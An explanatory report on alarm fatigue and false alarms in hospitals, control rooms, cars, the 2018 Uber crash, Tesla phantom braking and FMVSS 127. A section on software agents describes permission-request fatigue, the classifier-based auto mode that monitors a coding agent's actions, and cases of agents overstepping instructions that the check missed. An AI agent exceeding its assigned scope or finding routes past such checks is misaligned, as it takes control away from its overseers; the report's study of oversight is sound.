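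Responding to alarms also takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a week-long count of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive-care unit. About 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling patients or equipment, and only 5% led to a change in treatment.

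### Control rooms

Industrial control rooms have explicit limits on alarm rates. The usual references are the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), better known as EEMUA 191. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), whose definitions draw on both, defines an *alarm flood* as a rate too high for the operator to manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

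Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical limits for one operator:

| Measure | Target | Level that requires action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Above 3 |
| Alarms per hour | Below 12 | Above 18 |
| Alarms per day | Below 288 | Above 432 |
| Share of time in a flood | Below 1% | Above 5% |

The hourly target matches Erbacher's assumption about security analysts. For a person with ten robots, it again comes to 9.6 alarms per robot per shift.

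Keeping the average alarm rate under a limit doesn't guarantee that people will respond. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. That rate is above Emerson's target but below the level that requires action. During one incident the plant produced 8,500 alarms, about 12 a minute.

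If low sun sets off the detectors on all ten robots twice in the same ten minutes, their operator gets 20 alarms, which is a flood even if the rest of the shift is quiet. The limits in the table also cover only the number of alarms, so a control room could meet them all even if every alarm were false.

### Drivers who switch warnings off

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checks which warning systems are on in cars that owners bring to dealers for servicing. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reports that only a third of the Hondas in one study had lane departure warning on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. In a later study of 938 vehicles, described in The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017), lane departure warning was on in 51%, front crash prevention in 93%, and blind-spot monitoring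 in 99%.

Lane departure warnings go off when drivers change lanes without signalling, and ITS International notes that drivers may see these as false alarms. But the Hondas also had a simple button to turn off the lane warning, so annoyance may not explain the whole difference.

Drivers have since become more tolerant. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) found lane systems switched on in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles. Many newer cars vibrate the seat or steering wheel instead of making a sound, and more of them put the off switch in a settings menu. Almost all newer cars also steer gently back into the lane. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

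In the same survey, speed warnings were on in 71% of vehicles that gave them visually, but in only 14% of those that gave them audibly. Drivers may tolerate visual warnings partly because such warnings are easy to miss, so a high rate of use doesn't prove that a warning changes how people drive.

### Permission requests from software agents

Software agents that ask permission before they act create a similar problem, although their requests aren't novelty alarms. The user has to spot a rare dangerous request among many harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

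Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue. But most testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the main reason. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automatic check.

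Users also turn off permission requests. Anthropic says 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31, users approved a request that didn't make its effects clear.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

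### Fewer requests, but no closer attention

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who got fewer requests did not examine each one more carefully, which suggests that fatigue is not the whole problem. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task.

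| How requests reached the person | Average number of requests | Out-of-scope requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 40% |
| Actions that a model chose to refer | 10 | 46% |
| Actions referred under the person's own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The approval rate may be high partly because anyone who chose "never" for a kind of action got no requests about it. Eighteen actions may also be too few to cause much fatigue. But the result suggests that cutting the number of alarms won't be enough if people can't tell which ones matter.

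The driver surveys are also evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect. In the Honda study, all but one vehicle had forward collision warning on, while two-thirds had lane departure warning off, so drivers seem to judge each type of alarm separately. A false alarm may do less damage if its cause is obvious, such as low sun in the robot's video, than if the operator can't work out why it sounded.

### Designing alarms that people can use

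A *graded alert* becomes more intrusive as the danger becomes more likely or more urgent. IIHS suggests that speed warnings could start as visual and add sound or vibration only if the driver doesn't slow down. Surveyed drivers preferred visual warnings, which makes this plausible, but the survey didn't test graded warnings. Emerson recommends giving about 80% of control-room alarms low priority and only 5% high priority, because a high-priority label means little if every alarm has it.

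Grouping repeated alarms could remove many of them. One patient in the study by Drew and colleagues had a lasting irregular rhythm that caused 15,296 alarms. The same patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, at or just above the limit of 130, and caused another 15,433. Reporting the rhythm only when it started or stopped and raising the limit to 150 would have prevented most of these. A short delay before sounding the alarm can also help. In the cardiac unit, 91% of alarms about one part of the heart signal ended within a minute, too soon to indicate reduced blood flow. These figures don't show whether nurses would respond faster if there were fewer alarms, and a one-minute delay would be too long for an agent such as a robot near a kerb.

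Giving the reason for an alarm helps people check it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in deployed products show only a raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the action can be undone.

The evidence that better information makes people more careful is indirect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve certain risky actions without close review, but careful people may simply check both the changes and the actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans may be easier to judge, or they may need changing more often. If a wheel jams, the robot could send a few seconds of video with the message "expected to move 10 cm, moved 2 cm".

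The agent can also respond safely to an alarm without a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter checks potentially risky actions and would by itself block 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower check reviews whatever the filter flags, which reduces that share to 0.4%. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and it stops for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of an interruption.

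The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people caught 13.6%. It did less well on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Separate thresholds for the robot and the person

Automatic responses ease the conflict between the cost rule and the number of alarms people will tolerate. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false stops, the cost rule can justify a detector that alarms on 1% of normal steps. If those alarms come in bursts of 40 steps, one robot produces 72 false events per shift. A person who spent five minutes on each would need six hours to handle them.

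Suppose the robot instead drives at half speed during each four-second burst and takes a second look, for example by turning its camera. It calls a person only if the second look also indicates danger. The 72 slowdowns delay the robot by 144 seconds per shift. If the second look gives a false warning in 1% of safe cases, the robot makes 0.72 false calls per shift. Ten robots make about seven, which take the person 36 minutes to handle.

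These steps also make the calls more reliable. If a wheel jams once every 100 shifts and the second look catches 90% of jams, about one call in 81 is real, compared with one event in 7,200 without them. Most calls are still false, and with ten robots the person sees a real jam only about once every 11 shifts. The person has time to check each call carefully but may come to expect a false one. The robot should therefore stay at low speed until somebody answers.

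To catch jams that the second look misses, the robot can call a person anyway if the alarm continues for, say, ten seconds. Engineers should also review the record of slowdowns, because people may not notice that a detector is getting worse when nobody has to answer its alarms.

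## Suppressing alarms: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

The delivery robot drives at half speed while it checks whether an alarm is real. In 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars also checked possible emergencies, but they held back hard braking during the check. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona.

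The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The system's alarm was for imminent collisions, not for novelty, but Uber had the same problem with false alarms.

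### How the software lost track of her

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

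Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane or stationary |
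| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. She was walking from left to right, so by 1.2 seconds steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

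Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg, the woman the car hit, as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned that goal only to people near crosswalks. It could have predicted her path from her measured speed only if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept that classification.

A novelty detector might have slowed the car in response to the repeated changes in classification. How practical this would have been depends on how often classifications also changed in ordinary traffic.

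### One second without emergency braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software started *action suppression*, withholding the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

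If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed, provided that this could prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. Under this separate rule, the system would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

In Tempe, suppression lasted one second, from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The car's speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. At the average of those speeds, it travelled 18.7 metres (61 feet) in that second. The alert then sounded, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

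The cost of waiting is clearer from the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car before it reached her:

deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance)

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 3.6 m | 46 m/s² |

When suppression began, stopping required a deceleration above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the 9 m/s² that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. A second later, stopping required about five times the deceleration the car could achieve.

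The delay and the rule against braking to lessen a crash made each other worse. If a car brakes less than the formula requires, the required deceleration keeps rising. A situation that needed more than 7 m/s² at the start of the one-second delay would therefore need even more at the end, unless the hazard moved out of the way. By then the software would classify the crash as unavoidable and would not brake hard.

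Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its limit, and only 1.2 seconds were left. If the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the full 9 m/s² from the first instant, it would have stopped about a metre and a half short of her, but real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

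### Volvo's disabled systems

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These systems worked when a person was driving, but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

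Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because its braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had a stake in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

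### A threshold set in time

Action suppression works like a threshold on how long an alarm lasts. An alarm that disappears within a second causes no braking, no matter how severe it looked. This makes sense if most false alarms are brief, for example because the software misjudges an object's position for a few frames.

Suppose false emergencies last 0.3 seconds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, however long they have already lasted. Waiting 0.3 seconds would filter out 63% of them, and the car would travel about 6 metres in that time at 43 mph. Waiting one second would filter out 96%, but the car would travel 19 metres. The NTSB's reports do not give the number of false emergencies that Uber's delay filtered out, so it is unclear whether a shorter delay would have worked nearly as well.

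A fixed delay is also a poor fit for emergencies. Uber delayed only hard braking, which the car needs when time is short. Braking moderately during the check would be a better compromise. At 3 m/s², the car would lose nearly 7 mph in a second, and a false alarm would cause an ordinary slowdown instead of an emergency stop.

The NTSB said that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since an experimental system will have false alarms. But it objected that Uber had combined the delay with the rule against braking to make a crash less severe, and had too few other safeguards to protect people if the software failed.

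Regulators can also give developers a reason to set thresholds too high. California requires companies to report how often their self-driving systems disengage. According to the NTSB, critics say this requirement could encourage developers to make their systems less likely to disengage, even if the car then operates closer to its safety limits.

### Why the operator was a weak backup

Uber relied on the operator to recognise the danger and take over during the one-second suppression, but the system did not alert her when that second began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, students with a perfect alarm took about twice that long to press a key.

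The operator was also watching her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

An alert at the start of suppression might not have helped much, because the safety driver looked up about 0.2 seconds later anyway. Volvo's warning at 2.5 seconds before impact would have been more useful. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

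Uber's cars originally carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, after simplifying the recording task with a tablet, Uber gave both jobs to one person. This allowed it to run more cars, but it made inattention more likely, because the operator now had a reason to look away from the road and no one else was there to watch it.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they tend to get worse at it as the automation gets more reliable. The NTSB calls this *automation complacency*. Uber told operators to keep their hands over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, but supervisors rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing cameras. From April 2017 to February 2018, the recordings showed 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so Uber had evidence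 that its operators were an unreliable backup.

### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests.

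Action suppression therefore accounts for only part of the failure. The software had detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, when a gentle deceleration of 1.8 m/s² would have stopped the car. It lost the next 4.4 seconds because it could not predict Herzberg's path. Uber could have foreseen this problem. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and it trained operators to expect them.

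Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, it had a technical team for system safety but no separate division for operational safety. Such a division might have asked whether the combination of the delay, the disabled Volvo systems and the single operator was acceptable, even if each had seemed reasonable alone.

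### Early reports that braking was "disabled"

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, released two months after the crash, gave a simpler account. It quoted Uber as saying that, to reduce erratic behaviour, emergency braking was "not enabled" while the car was under computer control, and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking had been disabled. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Three Takeaways from NTSB’s Preliminary Report* (2018) said the crash highlighted the problem of false positives.

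The final report corrected this account. Volvo's emergency braking was off, but Uber's own system could brake hard after the one-second delay if that would prevent a crash. It also sounded an alert, though far too late. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published shortly before the final report, wrongly says the system alerted the driver as suppression began.

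Other details changed as well:

| | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds |
| Emergency recognised | 1.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Braking that counted as an emergency | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s², or building up faster than 5 m/s³ |
| Operator's attention | She said she was watching the system's screen and not using her phones | Her phone was streaming video |
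| Lighting | Streetlights did not directly light the crossing point | Streetlights were bright enough for an attentive driver to see her |

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It gradually shortened the suppression period and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to make a crash less severe, and its deceleration could build up at 20 m/s³ instead of 5.

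The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could predict pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on, and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command took priority. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

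Uber told the NTSB that removing suppression had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. That suggests better software can make such a delay unnecessary, but Uber reported the evidence and collected it at low speeds. At 25 mph, a car needs about a third of the braking distance it needs at 43 mph, so fewer situations require hard braking.

Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross the car's path, started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. Uber developed this version after the crash, so its success in this one case is weak evidence of how it would handle other unexpected behaviour. The simulation also didn't test the removal of action suppression,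 because the car braked early enough to avoid an emergency.

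## Unneeded braking and calls for help in deployed vehicles and robots

Uber delayed hard braking in its test cars because false alarms could trigger it. Cars sold to the public can also brake hard for no reason, and American drivers can report this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and investigates defects.

### Sudden braking in Teslas

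In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Its opening summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), cites 354 complaints over nine months among an estimated 416,000 cars. The drivers had been using features such as adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. They reported that their cars braked suddenly at highway speed, often several times in one drive. Many called it "phantom braking".

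NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without a recall. By then it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731 reports, for a total of 25,900 after NHTSA removed duplicates.

NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), gives several reasons for taking no action. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it in the lane. It didn't stop completely or leave its lane, and the driver usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA found no crashes and judged that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause one. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA called the demonstrated hazard low, but added that closing the case did not mean it had found the cars to have no safety defect.

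The argument about distance holds for most traffic. At 70 mph, a car one second behind a Tesla is about 31 metres away. If the Tesla loses 20 mph in one second, the harshest case in the typical range, and then holds its new speed, a following driver who does nothing will hit it after about four seconds. That is enough time for a driver watching the road to react, but perhaps not for one looking at a phone.

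The absence of crashes in the 25,900 reports is also fairly strong evidence that such events rarely end in one. If the reports were a random sample of these events, the 3/n rule would put the share that end in a crash below about one in 8,600, with 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, but drivers are probably more likely to report a crash than a scare, so the true share may be lower still.

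NHTSA distinguishes this braking from *automatic emergency braking*, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Emergency braking is active whether or not cruise control is on, and in these Teslas it comes with a sound and a visual warning. The braking in the complaints occurred only while cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driving features was on. A driver annoyed by it could therefore turn the feature off and still have emergency braking.

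The cause is less clear. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data also fitted the timing of its switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. A change of sensors can make an old threshold unsuitable, as new tyres can for the delivery robot. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 partly to reduce the braking. The later fall in reports is consistent with a successful fix, but drivers may also have got used to the braking, stopped using cruise control or stopped complaining.

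### Why complaints do not give a rate

The number of complaints depends on three quantities:

complaints = miles driven with the system on × false activations per mile × share of activations that drivers report

NHTSA's closing summary gives only the number of complaints. If each of the 695,000 cars covers 5,000 miles a year on cruise control, about 3.5 billion miles in total, the 45 reports in 2024 amount to one per 77 million miles. If drivers reported one event in 100, the cars braked needlessly once every 770,000 miles. If they reported one in 10,000, the cars did so every 7,700 miles. An owner would probably never experience needless braking at the first rate, but would experience it about every year and a half at the second.

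The share that drivers report also changes over time. NHTSA observed that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, media coverage and the opening of the investigation. According to the closing summary, complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 when the investigation opened less than seven weeks later. (The opening summary gives 354, and NHTSA doesn't explain the difference.) The cars may have been braking more often, but publicity alone could have caused the rise.

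The count also depends on who receives the complaints. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) itemises the complaints NHTSA received, which come to one per 588 cars. Adding Tesla's reports raises this to one per 27 cars. Neither figure is the share of cars affected, because one owner can complain repeatedly. The closing summary lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers without specifying which reports they cover. If they cover all 25,900 reports, those cars averaged about seven reports each and made up only 0.5% of the fleet. If every report came from a different car, the share was 3.7%.

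Tesla could measure the rate more directly by randomly sampling braking events from its cars' logs and having people check the video for a reason to brake. Dividing the estimated number of unneeded events by the miles driven with the system on would give a false activation rate. In 2022 and again in 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for data to quantify the problem, but the agency's closing summary gives no rate per mile.

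### Trucks that stop in their lane

In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating false automatic braking in certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints, far fewer than in the previous case. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in the magazine of an American truck drivers' association, reports that some trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026.

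The difference in severity could explain why NHTSA closed the Tesla case, with 1,182 complaints, but not the truck case, with 18. A driver behind a Tesla has to slow by 20 mph, while a driver behind a stopped truck has to stop or change lanes. Under the cost rule, a false stop by the truck has a much higher F, so the truck needs stronger evidence before it brakes. But a long investigation is weak evidence of a serious defect, because the Tesla case also took more than four years and NHTSA's staff has shrunk by 30% from its 2024 peak, according to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*.

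Truck drivers have also reported false braking, in comments on a proposal to require emergency braking in heavy vehicles. They blamed shadows from overpasses, and guardrails on curves. One driver told Land Line magazine that her truck braked falsely on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. The association that publishes Land Line opposes the proposal. These individual accounts show that false braking can be dangerous, but not how often it happens.

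An operator can't reuse a car's threshold for a truck without adjusting it. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes), and the association says each load changes how it stops. Liquid in a tanker, unlike paper towels in a van trailer, moves during braking. A heavier vehicle needs to start braking earlier to avoid a collision, when there is less evidence of one, but it may also do more harm if it brakes unnecessarily.

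### The two false-braking tests in the US standard

NHTSA has written a limit on false braking into its standard for emergency braking in cars and light trucks, known as FMVSS 127. It issued the standard in May 2024. The text in force, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires cars to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a range of track tests. It also requires them not to brake too much in two harmless scenes:

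1. **A steel plate.** The car drives at 80 km/h towards a flat plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that road crews lay over holes. Metal reflects radar well, so a system could mistake the plate for an obstacle.
2. **A gap between parked cars.** The car drives at 80 km/h between two stationary dummy vehicles that are 4.5 metres apart.

Testers run each scene with and without the driver braking. In the braking runs, they release the accelerator 2.1 seconds before the car would reach the plate or gap and press the brake 1.1 seconds before, hard enough to slow the car at about 0.4 g. These runs check that the system doesn't turn a driver's ordinary braking into an emergency stop.

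A car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration the driver's braking would produce. This limit allows quite noticeable false braking. A car that slowed steadily by 15 mph over three seconds would decelerate at about 0.23 g and pass, although that is within the range Tesla drivers complained about. A car that lost 10 mph in one second would decelerate at about 0.46 g and fail.

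The tests can identify a system that reliably brakes for a steel plate before the cars are sold, but they can't measure how often it will brake falsely in traffic. If a car passes 20 independent runs in one scene, its chance of failing the next could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and repeated runs over one plate in similar light aren't really independent. To demonstrate fewer than one false activation per 100,000 kilometres, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 kilometres of varied driving without one.

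The test conditions also leave out several of the situations that drivers have blamed for unneeded braking. The track must be dry and straight, with no rain or fog and no bridges or signs overhead. The sensors must be clean, and testers may not drive towards or away from a low sun. A car could pass both tests and still brake for an overpass, a guardrail on a bend or glare. These restrictions are sensible in a legal test, since the weather shouldn't decide whether a car passes, but a manufacturer also needs long clean runs on real roads, like those of the delivery robot.

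FMVSS 127 tests for missed dangers under a much wider range of conditions than it tests for false braking. With a stopped car ahead, for instance, testers can choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver does. Pedestrian tests include adults and a child, and some are run in the dark. A manufacturer struggling to avoid these collisions could lower its braking threshold, and the two false-braking tests might not reveal the resulting increase in unneeded braking.

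The standard forbids manufacturers from fitting an off switch for emergency braking, with exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. This will prevent drivers from switching it off in large numbers, as they did with lane warnings, but an owner whose car brakes for shadows will be able to do little except complain or sell the car.

### Why the standard is in dispute

Car manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard in June 2024, and NHTSA granted parts of their petitions that November. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes changes such as clearer rules for warning signals and the correction of an error in a pedestrian test. The industry's main association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, still went to court in January 2025 to have the standard repealed, as it announced in *Automakers Seek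 Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). The announcement calls emergency braking a "game-changing safety technology", so the association objects to the standard rather than the technology.

According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the standard. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA adopts a new one, although FenderBender's headline, *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, presents the extension as final. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and how testers check that a system detects its own malfunctions.

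NHTSA says it proposed the delay because the technology has progressed less than it expected. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cites preliminary tests of 2025 models that had trouble at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. Those results concern missed collisions, but the industry's public argument is partly about unneeded braking. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the association's president, John Bozzella, predicting that cars built to the current standard will behave unpredictably and frustrate drivers.

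Both arguments could be right. If a system can't distinguish a distant stopped car from a harmless object at 100 km/h, no threshold prevents both missed cars and false braking. But the association has a financial interest in a weaker standard, and erratic braking is easier to predict than to test for. Its argument would be more convincing with false activation rates from cars tuned to pass the standard. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests that the agency might reconsider if somebody can demonstrate a significant danger from unexpected braking.

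### Counting the crashes avoided as well

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion. These figures are forecasts, and they probably understate the full effect of emergency braking because many cars had it before the standard. The 20 manufacturers that made a voluntary pledge in 2016 had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023.

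The forecast can still be used to estimate roughly how much false braking is acceptable. If one in 1,000 extra false emergency stops injured somebody, the standard would have to cause 24 million of them a year to offset the 24,000 injuries it is forecast to prevent. If one in 100 did, it would take 2.4 million. This comparison treats all injuries as equally bad and leaves out deaths, both prevented and caused.

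The Tesla reports suggest that injuries from false braking are rare, but those reports describe brief slowdowns under cruise control. Emergency braking can be much harder, and a full stop in a lane is more dangerous. NHTSA forecasts how many crashes better detection would prevent, but there is no equally good estimate of how many false detection would cause, because data are missing on the extra false stops per mile and the share of them that injure people.

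### How often driverless vehicles ask for help

A driverless taxi that encounters something it can't interpret usually slows down or stops and contacts a person. In *remote assistance*, the person answers a question, approves a plan or suggests another one, while the vehicle's software keeps driving. In *remote driving*, the person controls the vehicle directly. Remote assistance resembles the deferral described earlier for the delivery robot, and the number of requests would be a good measure of how often a vehicle's surroundings are too unfamiliar or ambiguous for its software.

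Companies do not publish how often remote staff help their vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them for this figure, per mile or per trip. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, says that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to answer. Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

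The companies gave different reasons. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves, and that companies have no standard way to count requests, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidential information. May Mobility's point about comparisons is fair, but it supports creating a standard definition. A company could still publish its own rate each year, counted the same way, so readers could see whether it falls.

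According to Motional's letter, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional credits better lane changes and avoidance. These are shares of requests, so they don't show whether the total number fell. Suppose there were 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. The total would now be about 11 if the other 10 stayed constant, or 1,500 if the 90 stayed constant and other requests grew. The first case is far more plausible.

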